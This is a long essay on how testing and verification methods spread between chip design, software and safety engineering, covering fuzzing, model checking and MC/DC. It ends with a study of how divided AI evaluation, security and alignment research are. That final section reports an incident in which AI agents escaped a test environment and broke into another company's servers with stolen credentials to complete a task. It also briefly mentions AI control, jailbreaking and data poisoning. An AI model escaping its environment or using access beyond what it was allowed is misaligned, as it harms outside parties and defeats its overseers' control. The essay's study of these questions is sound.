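AFL's advantage was that it ran without human intervention between tests. It needed no list of situations to cover and no constraints on the inputs, and it worked on any program that read a file. In coverage-driven verification, an engineer had to write the list and the constraints for each design and then keep interpreting the results.

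Chip engineers, however, could recognise a wrong answer by comparing the chip's result with that of a reference model, a second, simpler description of the chip that computes what the result should be. Any disagreement between the two results was a possible bug.

Suppose a random tester runs the mixer controller that had no rule for a door opening in mid-run, with the door sensor and both buttons equally likely to be on or off at each reading. The motor will be running with the door open after about 28 readings on average. None of the three hand-written tests in the first section found this fault. A chip engineer's monitor for `always (!closed -> next !run)` would report it immediately. AFL would also reach the fault quickly but would not report it, because the program neither crashes nor hangs. AFL would have missed the Pentium's wrong quotients for the same reason.

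Programmers can add such checks to a fuzzer. AFL's page suggests making a program crash on purpose when, for example, two arithmetic libraries give different results for the same input. It calls the practice underused and says that adding such a check usually takes very little time.

Brandt and colleagues tried to get Mozilla's developers to add the missing checks. They used a fuzzer to generate tests that reached untested parts of Firefox, then filed 13 reports asking developers to complete the tests by stating what the code should do. Six reports got no reaction. The developers who did respond mostly discussed whether the code was worth testing, and in one case a developer deleted the function. Thirteen reports are too few to prove much, but the responses suggest that reaching untested code is of limited use to developers who don't think the code matters.

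### Fuzzing returns to chips

Laeufer and colleagues knew the hardware work on coverage-directed generation, but they credited "the software testing community" with the new ideas in RFUZZ. RFUZZ therefore transferred a method from software testing to hardware verification, although software testers themselves credit security researchers with it.

RFUZZ applied AFL's ways of altering files to the inputs of a circuit. For speed, it ran the circuit on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire by loading a new design. It needed a new definition of coverage, so it recorded how the tests exercised the control signals of multiplexers, the switches a circuit often uses to choose between two signals. This is roughly the hardware version of taking a branch both ways. Laeufer and colleagues also had to add a quick way to reset the circuit, since a test is repeatable only if it always starts from the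 same state.

*Fuzzing Hardware Like Software*, by Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2022), took a more direct route. Chip simulators already translate a circuit into a program, usually in C or C++, so the group produced that program with Verilator, a free simulator, and ran AFL on it. Software verification researchers later did much the same, translating circuits into C for a different kind of tool.

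Trippel and colleagues still had to handle two differences between circuits and ordinary programs. First, a circuit doesn't crash, so they made the simulation crash whenever an assertion failed, and could also make it crash when the result disagreed with a reference model. Second, a program typically reads one file, while a circuit receives new input at every clock tick. They therefore treated the file AFL generated as a list of commands, each telling the simulation to wait for one tick, read from an address or write a value to an address. Many circuits receive commands like these over a shared connection called a bus, so the setup worked for any circuit with the same type of bus.

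The first experiment used 480 generated digital locks, each of which opens only after a particular sequence of codes. AFL reached similar coverage about a hundred times faster than constrained random testing. This is a real advantage, but the comparison suits fuzzing unusually well. Each correct code puts the lock in a new state, which AFL can detect as progress. The random tester got no feedback, whereas a working engineer would at least have looked at the coverage report. A model checker might also have done well on the smaller locks.

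In the second, more informative experiment, Trippel and colleagues fuzzed five components of OpenTitan, a security chip that Google was helping to develop. They looked for one real bug and four artificial ones from a hardware hacking competition. AFL found four of the five within ten minutes and the last within ten hours. The researchers knew about the bugs in advance, so this doesn't show how many unknown bugs the method would find. On other circuits, their method covered about a quarter more lines of code than RFUZZ after a day (the paper gives both 24.76% and 26.70%).

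### Bugs in processors

Much of the later work is on processors. Each test is a short program, and the reference model is a simulator that carries out the same instructions. *The Emergence of Hardware Fuzzing* (Saravanan and Pudukotai Dinakarrao, 2024) describes several such fuzzers. TheHuzz, for example, alters individual bits of instructions, which can make them illegal, runs the altered instructions in a standard commercial simulator, and compares the results with the reference model's. It also learns which alterations tend to increase coverage and uses them more often. In effect, it combines automatic alteration from software fuzzing with the chip engineers' reference model.

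Random alteration is wasteful here, because changing a few bits in a program usually makes it illegal or pointless. *What the Fuzz! Pushing Beyond Randomness in Hardware Security with Generative AI* (Singh, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) reviews fuzzers that use AI models to write the test programs instead. One of these, GenHuzz, uses an AI model trained on low-level code. GenHuzz runs each program on both the processor design and the reference model, and rewards the AI model for programs that are legal and varied and that reach new parts of the design.

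GenHuzz found ten previously unknown vulnerabilities in three open-source processor designs, RocketChip, BOOM and CVA6. Five had severity scores above 7.3 out of 10. Several appeared only after a coordinated sequence of instructions that random changes would be unlikely to produce. The three designs have probably had less checking than a commercial processor from Intel or AMD, so the results are better evidence of what the method can find than of how many bugs remain in the chips most people use. However, *Bridging the Gap between Hardware Fuzzing and Industrial Verification* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2024 that found vulnerabilities in industrial designs too.

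Simulating the design is still the bottleneck. GoldenFuzz, a later fuzzer in Singh and colleagues' review, first trains its AI model using only the reference model, which runs much faster than a simulation of the design. It starts simulating the design once the AI model has learned to write legal programs.

### Why it took so long

The lack of a crash, the most obvious difference between chips and programs, only weakly explains the delay. Chip engineers already had assertions and reference models, and Trippel's group could make AFL treat a failed assertion as a crash. The difference probably has more effect on which designs people choose to test, because processors come with a published instruction set and often a ready-made simulator, while somebody has to write a reference model for a new kind of circuit from scratch.

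The work required for each new design explains more. Trippel and colleagues point out that earlier coverage-directed methods needed a separate coverage measure and generator for each circuit. An engineer who already has to write constraints may see little reason to build a second system to adjust them. Programmers could already use AFL with almost no setup, and Laeufer and colleagues likewise promised "minimal setup".

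Proprietary tools made the setup harder to reduce. AFL could measure coverage with little overhead because free compilers let outsiders add instructions to any program, but the leading chip simulators are commercial products with secret source code. Ma and colleagues found that collecting coverage and altering inputs could take more than 90% of a hardware fuzzer's time, leaving the rest for simulating the chip. The simulators produced detailed reports for people to read, but the fuzzer needed only a list of counts.

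Ma and colleagues could not change a commercial simulator, so they changed Verilator. Fuzzing became 12.7 times faster on average on a single thread, and 361 times faster with 64 threads. Most of the larger speedup comes from running tests in parallel, but the single-thread speedup is still large for fairly simple changes. Closed tools can't be the whole explanation, because the companies that sold the simulators could have made these changes themselves. Apparently too few customers asked for them.

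Differences over coverage explain the slow uptake since 2018 better than they explain the delay before it. Ma and colleagues report that industry engineers have little interest in RFUZZ's count of switches, because their test plans call for coverage of lines and listed situations. It is hard to tell from the switches whether a particular line has been tested. Ma and colleagues also write that companies won't accept a translated model in place of the original design unless they can be sure the two behave identically. That is a good reason not to rely on Trippel's method alone, but companies could still run it alongside the usual tests, as Trippel's group proposed, because an engineer can replay any suspected bug on the original design.

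Security concerns may have encouraged work on hardware fuzzing. Researchers disclosed the Spectre flaw in January 2018, and RFUZZ appeared that November. That was too soon for Spectre to have inspired much of RFUZZ, but it may well have attracted later researchers. Trippel and colleagues, who published at a security conference, count 247 reported vulnerabilities in Intel products since 1999, over 77% of them in the last four years of the count. Some of that increase must come from more people looking for vulnerabilities.

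Academic fashion also kept people in the two fields from noticing each other's work. Hollander complained that university researchers preferred formal verification and called everything else "testing", with some disdain. Zalewski had a similar complaint about software. In Foretellix's *Security research is pretty relevant for us* (2015), Hollander quotes Zalewski's preliminary survey of how people find serious vulnerabilities. Fuzzers were everywhere, while the more sophisticated methods that academics favoured appeared to be "unheard of". Both men were defending their own specialities. One of Hollander's readers told him that formal verification cost less per bug found, and another that much chip simulation still used tests written by hand. But if academics neglected random testing in both fields, few of the people paid to read widely would have been in a position to connect the two.

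Kerstin Eder of the University of Bristol, who had worked on coverage-directed generation, gave Hollander a practical reason for the neglect. Before she can begin, a researcher has to find a complicated chip design, understand it well, and build the equipment to test it. Universities reward papers, and all of that time is "lost in paper writing". Open-source processors have since removed part of this obstacle. Laeufer and colleagues tested RFUZZ on a 64-bit open-source processor, and GenHuzz found its ten vulnerabilities in open-source processors too.

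## What moved methods across and what kept them apart

Open-source processors helped fuzzing reach chip design about five years after AFL's release. Fault trees took about 25 years to reach the Therac-25's software, although drawing one requires only paper and a pencil. The table compares these two cases with the other four.

| Case | What crossed | From and to | How long it took | Who carried it | What triggered it | What stayed behind |
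|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Hazard analysis that includes software | System safety engineers to software developers | About 25 years, to AECL's 1987 analysis | Marion Moon, Nancy Leveson, the FDA | A torpedo project, then the overdoses | Testers' knowledge of how little a test record can prove |
| VIPER | Machine-checked proof | University logicians to a defence laboratory | About 20 years from the first program proofs | Avra Cohn | Plans for a chip fit for aircraft and reactors | A finished proof down to the gates |
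| Pentium | Proof of arithmetic circuits | University researchers to Intel | Five years to form a team (1990–1995), then well over ten to replace tests | Carl-Johan Seger, John O'Leary | The $475 million recall | Exhaustive proof of control logic and firmware |
| Model checking | Automatic search for violations | Program researchers to chip makers, then back to programs | About ten years out, five years back (1999–2004) | Edmund Clarke, Kenneth McMillan, Daniel Kroening | Better algorithms | McMillan's 2003 proof method, for almost twenty years |
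| MC/DC | Circuit-testing ideas and levels of severity | Chip engineers and safety engineers to avionics testers | About 12 years (1980–1992) | Chilenski and Miller, then NASA's tutorial | Certification of aircraft software | Hazard analysis as a guide to individual tests |
| Fuzzing | Random testing guided by coverage | Software security researchers to chip researchers | About five years (2013–2018) | The RFUZZ group | A free tool that needed little setup | Checks against a reference model, which few software fuzzers use |

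The durations aren't strictly comparable. Those for the Therac-25 and the Pentium end when a company relied on the method, but those for fuzzing and the return of model checking to programs end at the first research tool. Industrial chip engineers still show little interest in RFUZZ's measure of coverage, so the five-year figure makes the transfer of fuzzing look quicker than it was. The methods in the VIPER and Pentium cases came from university researchers outside the three engineering communities.

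### The thing checked and who pays for it

The three fields may have kept separate methods because they check different things. A chip is finite and expensive to recall, a program is usually easy to patch, and a system with people in it also includes what they do, such as a cleaner taping down a door sensor. If so, we would expect exhaustive methods in chip design, testing in software, and hazard analysis in whole systems, which is roughly what happened. This explanation also fits the fact that model checking succeeded on chips first, although researchers had proposed it for programs.

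The nature of the object seems to explain where a method first took hold better than where it stopped. From the Pentium Pro onwards, Intel could repair some bugs after sale, yet it went on to use more proof. Aviation also counts against this explanation, because a logical formula is subject to MC/DC in a program, but the same formula on a chip is covered by a different document. VIPER was small, finite and designed for proof, but Cohn still could not justify the work of finishing a proof.

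Another possible explanation is that a company works harder to prevent bugs when it would bear the losses they cause. Intel paid for the recall and then invested in proof. AMD had no such recall but would have had to pay for one, so its early use of proof also fits. At AECL, the patients suffered first, and the company had done little testing.

But chip makers mostly ignored coverage-directed generation for almost twenty years, even though escaped bugs were costing them money then too. Aircraft makers have a great deal to lose from a software failure, yet most people surveyed in 1999 thought MC/DC cost too much. An organisation that bears the losses has a reason to spend money on checking, but it may well spend it on more of what it already does.

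### Rules, tools and ideas of evidence

Standards are the best explanation for the adoption of MC/DC. They also kept communities apart, since separate documents for airborne software and airborne chips gave each group its own rules. But Intel adopted proof, and chip researchers tried fuzzing, without a standard requiring either. Britain's 1991 defence standard called for formal proof of the most critical programs, yet such proofs were still rare a few years later. MC/DC may have caught on more easily because it takes less work. Even a long decision needs only a few dozen tests, while a proof could take a specialist months.

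Access to tools explains much of the fuzzing case, since AFL was free and the leading chip simulators were closed. Solvers and CBMC also spread as programs that outsiders could download. But access doesn't explain the cases of fault trees, which need no special tool, or McMillan's algorithm, which was public all along.

Differing ideas of evidence mattered most at AECL, which made the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine. Its analysts wanted failure rates and left out programming errors, which don't have failure rates in the usual sense. These differences mattered less in the case of the VIPER microprocessor, because its designers and critics largely agreed about what had been proved. At Intel, people who trusted proofs and people who trusted simulation ended up on the same team.

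None of the five explanations fits every case, but the effort a method takes and the standards that apply explain more together than separately. Intel adopted proof after a loss, avionics companies adopted MC/DC because certification called for it, and AECL analysed its software under pressure from the FDA. VIPER had no comparable push from its buyers or the ministry. Fuzzing and model checking needed less of a push because they took less work to try. The effort was mostly specialists' time, and somebody other than the engineers often had to make it worthwhile.

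### Boundary work, boundary objects and trading zones

Sociologists and historians of science have studied two things that cost doesn't explain: how groups come to regard themselves as separate, and how they manage to work together anyway.

Scientists gain authority and money by persuading the public that their rivals are doing something else. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, called this boundary work. His examples include John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who campaigned for public support of science. Tyndall described science as practical and based on observation when he contrasted it with religion, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he contrasted it with engineering. Gieryn doesn't accuse him of bad faith, because science is all of these things. He expects boundary work when a profession wants to expand into another's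 territory, exclude rivals from its own, or protect its independence. He thinks specialties within science probably use it against one another too.

The campaign for software safety resembles Tyndall's in that Leveson stressed the field's difference from one neighbour and its connection to another. Its advocates set safety apart from reliability and security, yet Leveson told Fowler and Pierce that safety had traditionally belonged to systems engineering. The difference between safety and reliability is real, as the reactor accident in England shows. But evidence of boundary work doesn't show whether a field deserves to be separate, because people may use the same words to make a sound technical distinction and to claim a subject as their own.

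Star and Griesemer (1989) studied how people cooperate across such boundaries, and write in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* that "consensus is not necessary for cooperation". Their case was a natural history museum in Berkeley whose director, Joseph Grinnell, depended on amateur collectors. The amateurs wanted to preserve California's wildlife, while Grinnell wanted evidence about how environments affect evolution. He gave them precise instructions for preserving each animal and a standard form for recording its habitat and the time of capture. Because the instructions explained how to collect but not why, the amateurs could follow them without accepting his theories.

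They define boundary objects as things flexible enough for each group's needs but stable enough for all of them to recognise, and describe four types:

- repositories, such as the museum's collection;
- ideal types, such as a species, which doesn't describe any one specimen exactly;
- coincident boundaries, such as the outline of California, which collectors filled with campsites and biologists with ecological zones;
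- standardised forms, like the ones Grinnell's collectors completed.

The text files that engineers give to SAT solvers resemble those forms, and public collections of solver problems are repositories. The fit is imperfect, because Star and Griesemer say that boundary objects are loosely structured in common use and more tightly structured when one group works with them. A solver file has the same rigid structure for everyone, and only the meaning of its variables changes. *Ceci n’est pas un objet-frontière !* ("This is not a boundary object!") argues that researchers often reduce the concept to such flexible interpretation and neglect how the groups organise their work. By that stricter standard, the solver format may not be a boundary object.

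Grinnell's arrangement helps explain why the format did so little to unite hardware and software verification. His collectors could contribute for years without learning any evolutionary theory. Similarly, someone can write a faster solver for chip designers without ever hearing about McMillan's algorithm, which belonged to the tools built on top of solvers.

In *Trading Zone*, the historian of physics Peter Galison looks at closer collaboration. He borrows the anthropologists' observation that two peoples can agree on an exchange without agreeing on what the goods mean. They may develop a pidgin, a simplified trading language, which can later grow into a full language.

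Galison's main example is the wartime radar laboratory at MIT, where physicists and engineers worked side by side. Radio engineers there often replaced a complicated device in their calculations with a simple circuit that had the same inputs and outputs. The theorist Julian Schwinger learned to do this for radar. After the war he used a similar approach in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, by leaving out details that did not affect measurable results. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison adds that outside forces such as war can drive groups to trade, and he asks what each side leaves behind when they trade.

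At Intel, the outside force was the recall. Testers didn't need to understand the mathematics behind the monitors that later checked the proofs' assumptions. They only needed to know that a monitor had reported a violation. This is a good example of what Galison calls "incomplete coordination". His idea of trade between fields describes the monitors well, but it doesn't describe what happened with one part of the Core i7, where proof eventually replaced most of the testing. The physicists and engineers he wrote about kept their separate professions.

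### Counting how ideas spread

Statistical studies can follow thousands of ideas through scientific papers, but not through engineering practice. In *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026) classified more than three million articles. The share whose main contribution was a new method rose from about 20% in 1980 to 40% in 2019, with the sharpest change in the early 1990s. They think research across disciplines favours methods that many fields can reuse. But they counted papers that introduce methods, not papers that borrow them, so methods may have become more common without moving between fields more often.

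*How New Ideas Diffuse in Science* (Cheng, Smith and colleagues, 2023) followed nearly 60,000 new ideas through 38 million publications. Ideas spread further when they reached large networks of unrelated authors, when authors used them consistently, and when they fitted existing lines of research. These conditions mattered more later in an idea's life. The third condition fits the cool reception of RFUZZ, whose measure of coverage did not match engineers' test plans. These findings are correlations, and a better idea may both attract more authors and spread further.

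New biomedical concepts have been spreading less widely. Berkes and Gaetani (2026), in *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, compared the papers that introduced each concept with those that took it up over the next ten years. By their measure of the distance between the two sets, concepts from 2009 spread about half a standard deviation less broadly than those from 1980. The abstracts that introduced concepts also became more technical, with the share of common words falling from 83.4% in 1980–1994 to 79.3% in 1995–2009.

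Berkes and Gaetani explain this with a model of how scientists choose their words. In the model, each potential user needs some minimum understanding of an idea, between 0 and 1, before she can apply it. If those minimums are spread evenly and researchers in a field understand the idea to degree 0.7, 70% of the field's potential users will adopt it. Technical language helps close colleagues understand the idea, while distant ones understand it better in plain language.

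Suppose an engineer can describe a new method in either way to two fields of equal size:

| Description | Adoption in her own field | Adoption in the other field | Total | Total if her own field counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Plain | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

The plain description gains more users overall, but if a specialist's career depends twice as much on her own field as on the others, she will choose the technical one. Each specialist can therefore make a sensible choice that leaves the fields as a whole worse off. The numbers here are invented, and engineers may behave differently from biomedical researchers. But the incentive is easy to recognise in any field with its own conferences.

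A method can also spread between fields whose researchers rarely work together. *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem* (Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) reports that developers of AI methods rarely collaborate with those who apply them in other sciences. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) reports that researchers using AI in neuroscience formed a distinct group that published in a small set of journals. Bounded model checking likewise moved from chips to C programs while the hardware and software verification communities stayed largely separate.

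### The case for staying separate

Keeping the methods separate may have been a sensible division of labour rather than an obstacle. Galison argues that science is strong because it is disunified. When one tradition changes abruptly, others carry on, much as a laminated material can hold together when one layer fails.

Engineers also have practical reasons to specialise. Intel spent many person-years on the Core i7 proofs, even with specialists and earlier proofs to build on. That much effort would make no sense for a misspelt menu that a programmer can fix the same day. Methods that develop separately may also miss different bugs. At Intel, simulation and formal verification each seem to have caught bugs that the other would have missed, whereas engineers who had all been trained the same way might have shared the same blind spots.

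Several methods that finally crossed between communities did not bring large gains. McMillan's algorithm was competitive with the leading ways of verifying programs, but not far better. In the tests by Ates and colleagues, software verifiers found hardly any circuit faults that hardware tools doing the same kind of search had missed. Each community had already developed good methods of its own, so it lost little by ignoring its neighbour's.

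This argument is convincing for solvers and verifiers. It is weaker for fuzzing, because GenHuzz combined ideas from both fields and found previously unknown vulnerabilities, although its AI model was partly responsible for that result.

The argument fails for the Therac-25. AECL's safety analysts needed to find out what the testers had done, though they did not need to become testers. Galison doesn't defend isolation either. He compares science to a cable, an image he takes from the philosopher Charles Peirce, who wrote that the cable is strong only if its fibres are "intimately connected". Specialisation seems to have done little harm when two communities solved similar problems in parallel, but great harm when one based its analysis on the other's conclusion without examining it.

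### How much six cases can establish

Five possible causes, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways. The six cases cover at most six of those combinations, so comparing the cases cannot isolate the effect of any one cause.

The cases also overlap, so they provide fewer than six independent pieces of evidence. Clarke and Bryant contributed to the research behind both Intel's proofs and model checking. Cohn used the theorem prover HOL for VIPER, and Intel later modelled its own prover on HOL. Leveson helped write both the main account of the Therac-25 and the satellite study of MC/DC. Many of the people who described these events also took part in them.

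All six cases left good records because something succeeded or went badly wrong. A company that tried model checking in 1995 and gave it up would probably not have published a paper about it. Cheng and colleagues partly avoid this problem by including ideas that soon faded, but they too can count only ideas that someone wrote down.

Nobody can rerun the 1990s without the Pentium recall, either, and even AMD is a poor comparison because its engineers knew about the bug.

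### Conditions for transfer

Methods can cross between communities without some of the conditions often thought necessary. Model checking and fuzzing both crossed without an accident to prompt the move. Intel's mixed teams showed that the two communities don't have to agree on what counts as evidence. The communities don't have to merge either.

Three conditions hold up better:

- Somebody has to know both fields well enough to rebuild the method for its new use. Every case in the table has such a person or group, although historical accounts tend to credit individuals whether or not they were essential. McMillan's algorithm is better evidence, because publication alone did not get it into software verifiers.
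- Somebody must have a reason to pay for the work, whether from fear of a loss or because a customer or regulator insists. The less work a method takes to try, the less this matters.
- The method has to fit what the receiving engineers already do, as Intel's monitors and Microsoft's driver checker did.

VIPER met the first condition but not the second, and its proof stopped halfway.

These conditions help a method move between fields, but they don't ensure that it makes anything safer. The borrowers also have to check the assumptions behind the result they borrow. Intel's engineers did this with their monitors, but AECL's analysts apparently never checked how well the company had tested its software.

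## How divided evaluation, security and alignment research are

Researchers in three fields try to keep AI systems from doing harm. Evaluation researchers measure what AI models can do and tend to do. AI security researchers protect AI systems from attackers, and protect other systems from AI that is misused or misbehaves. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Each field relies on conclusions from the others, much as AECL's safety analysts relied on its testers.

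An incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026 concerned all three fields. A swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they needed information for a task. A security researcher would ask how the agents got out of one system and into another, an alignment researcher why they were willing to break in, and an evaluation researcher whether earlier tests could have predicted it. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate.

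### Three kinds of research

| | Evaluation | Security | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical question | What can this model do, and what does it tend to do? | Could someone steal, corrupt or misuse this system, or could it attack others? | Does this system pursue the aims we intended? |
| Where the work appears | Company reports on new models, evaluators' reports, machine learning conferences | Security conferences, machine learning conferences, company and think-tank reports | Preprints, company websites, online forums, machine learning conferences |
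| Who employs or funds it | AI companies, governments, nonprofits, specialist firms | AI companies, security companies, governments, universities | AI companies, philanthropies, governments, universities |
| Usual evidence | Scores on tests | A working attack, or a defence that survives one | Experiments on models, including some trained to misbehave |

AI companies publish many evaluations outside journals and conferences, in the system cards they release with new models. According to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, OpenAI's system cards run to 60 pages and contain much of the company's public safety work. Evaluators usually offer scores as evidence, and researchers often disagree about what the scores mean. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analysed 163 papers that combine or debate the concerns of AI safety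 and AI ethics, and found that about three-quarters discussed what it takes to support a claim of safety.

Security researchers worry more about theft and sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks what the field should do, drawing on more than 20 experts in industry, government and research. Its top priority is a national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. It also lists sharing incident reports, limiting what AI agents may do, and building tamper-proof hardware for a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells the kind of testing and auditing the paper recommends. They disclose this, and RAND, the research institute that employs several of the others, had independent reviewers look for bias. Still, the ranking is better evidence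 of what security researchers work on than of what a government should pay for.

A security researcher can usually prove that a weakness exists by exploiting it, but alignment researchers often have the harder job of showing that a model won't do something, even in situations nobody has tried. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked how ten alignment papers handled this. Nine discussed their limitations and four reported worst cases, but none cited an independent check of its main claim.

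Ten papers is a small sample. When a researcher finds no examples among *n* papers, the upper end of the usual 95% interval is about

3.84 / (*n* + 3.84)

which is 27.8% for ten papers. More than a quarter of alignment papers could therefore have had an independent check without any turning up in the sample. Navaie also coded the papers alone, and he proposes a code of practice that would require such checks. But the result is plausible, because somebody has to pay for checking. VIPER's proof got outside readers because RSRE and NASA paid them.

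Most of the money for alignment comes from companies that build AI. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work full time on adjusting models' behaviour through training, which most of the industry funds. Philanthropies and governments also fund smaller specialities, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model, which employs between 10 and 50 people. At five large AI companies, the safety teams made up less than 5% of the staff. These numbers are rough because Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry.

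### Where safety ends and security begins

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British institute's new name describes its work poorly. Arb Research lists it among the groups that study AI control, which means getting useful work out of a model that may be trying to get around its safeguards. Many people would consider that alignment research, or at least closely related to it.

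Several papers have tried to separate safety from security. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, do so by intent: safety deals with accidents and security with deliberate attacks. Their example shows that protection against accidents can be useless against an attacker. Alice sends Bob the number 120 with a check digit of 3, the last digit of the sum 1 + 2 + 0. If noise changes 120 to 170, the digits add up to 8 and Bob notices the error. But an attacker who changes the number to 920 can also change the check digit to 1, and Bob will suspect nothing. To stop her, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

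The distinction is harder to apply when an AI system is the attacker. As far as anyone has reported, no malicious person directed OpenAI's agents, so the agents' behaviour was a safety failure by Lin and colleagues' definitions. But Hugging Face had to deal with a break-in that used stolen credentials, an ordinary security problem. Gekker and colleagues' experts had already ranked a related case, AI systems that attack the computers they run on, fifth on their list of the most cost-effective things to work on.

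*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) draws a different distinction, taken from older engineering. Safety work looks for harm a system could do to its surroundings, while security work protects the system from them. A threat can then be one type of hazard, so a safety analysis can include a security analysis. This distinction handles the agents better because it doesn't depend on whether anyone intended the harm. The network company Cisco, in its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), defines AI safety much more broadly, to include fairness, transparency and human values.

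Any count of the research depends on these definitions. *The state of global AI safety research*, from ETO, a project that tracks scientific publications, counted about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022. It included work on fairness and on data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data. A security researcher might classify the data poisoning articles as security research, and an ethicist might classify the fairness articles as ethics.

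### What the network studies measure

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is a detailed study of co-authorship that measures the division between AI safety and AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and surveillance. It counts security research mostly as part of safety, so its results can't show how far apart evaluation, security and alignment are.

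Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. A paper was "pure safety" if all its keywords came from the safety list, "pure ethics" if they all came from the ethics list, and otherwise "mixed". They labelled each author by combining the scores of that author's papers, then linked co-authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

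Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the share of links that join two people with the same label. Suppose Ana and Ben write about safety, and Carla and Dev about ethics. If Ana has written with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with Dev, two of the three links join people in the same field, so homophily is 67%. Among the real authors it was 83.1%. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller kept the links but shuffled the labels at random, homophily was significantly lower, so the division is not due to chance.

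It is probably less severe than they suggest, however. They describe the 83.1% as collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on one subject. But two people who have each written only about one subject, and not the same one, can't have written a paper together. The links between the two sides must therefore involve some of the mixed authors, who made up 51% of the network. The published percentages fit together exactly if Roytburg and Miller placed every mixed author on one side or the other. For every 100 links across the divide, there would then be 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

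277 / (277 + 100) = 73.5%

214 / (214 + 100) = 68.2%

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

If so, the 83.1% describes people who lean towards one subject, and about half of them had also touched on the other. This suggests more contact between the subjects than the 83.1% alone does, although one paper with keywords from both lists was enough to classify an author as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller also report that contact between the two sides depends on very few people. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors connecting safety researchers to ethics researchers. In the small example, the chain from Ana to Dev runs through Ben and Carla. In the real network, 88.1% of the chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but in their detailed results the 5% refers to authors.

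The figure was still 86.4% when the labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration has nothing to do with safety and ethics and is weak evidence that the connection is fragile. A few people have many co-authors, and short chains between any two groups tend to run through them. Better evidence of a gap is that only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But pairs of ethics researchers were that close even less often, at 15.0%.

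The study is a poor guide to the division between evaluation, security and alignment research because of how it treats security. Its safety keywords include "jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its rules), "prompt injection" (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) and "red teaming", all of which security researchers study. "Data privacy" is on the ethics list. A security researcher who studied both jailbreaks and leaks of private data could therefore appear to connect safety and ethics without having worked with an ethicist. Roytburg and Miller also told the language model to leave out work on traditional cybersecurity. Only one of the twelve conferences, SaTML, specialises in security, and it supplied 112 of the 6,442 papers.

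*What holds AI safety together?*, a smaller study by social science doctoral students, looked at 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025. Over 95% of the papers' 1,815 authors belonged to a single connected network. Universities were at its centre, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a lot but collaborated less with outsiders. Fewer than 10% of the authors had several affiliations, but they held over 60% of the most important connecting positions. The students compare AI safety to a trading zone, Galison's term for a place where groups cooperate without merging.

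Being connected is a low standard, because one shared author is enough to join two large groups. The students also chose the papers by hand, starting from those researchers in the field consider classics, and readers objected that 200 was too few. People who write many papers are also more likely to list several affiliations and to hold a central position. But the study suggests that many people in AI safety have worked in more than one kind of institution, and every method transfer in the earlier cases needed somebody who knew both sides.

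The newest count, Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, written with Serena Oduro, covers 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Silva and Oduro's main subject is how rarely this research considers racial harm, but they also sorted the 2,182 safety papers by topic. Their topics can be grouped roughly like this:

| Kind of research | Topics included | Papers | Share |
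|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Studying and monitoring what happens inside models | 779 | 36% |
| Closest to security | Red-teaming, adversarial robustness, safeguards | 673 | 31% |
| Closest to alignment | Alignment training, oversight, scheming, control, theory | 567 | 26% |
| Closest to evaluation | Tests for harmful behaviour and dangerous abilities, audits | 115 | 5% |
| Other | Policy, groups of AI systems, biological risk and the rest | 48 | 2% |

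Only 11 papers evaluated dangerous capabilities and only two were about control. Both subjects get a lot of attention in company reports and on the forums where alignment researchers post, so a count of conference papers must miss a large part of the field. None of the ten conferences is a security conference. We also can't tell from a count of topics whether the same people work on several of them.

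Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh report the most dramatic figure. They classified 3,555 papers on AI safety and AI ethics and put 95.4% in a category they call "disengagement". They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, so they added papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, which makes their collection broader than the others. They define disengagement as a refusal to deal with the tensions between the fields, but they measured whether a paper discussed the other field in any depth. A paper on the internal circuits of a language model may have no reason to discuss hiring discrimination. By the same standard, nearly every paper on proving Intel's arithmetic correct would count as disengaged from system safety.

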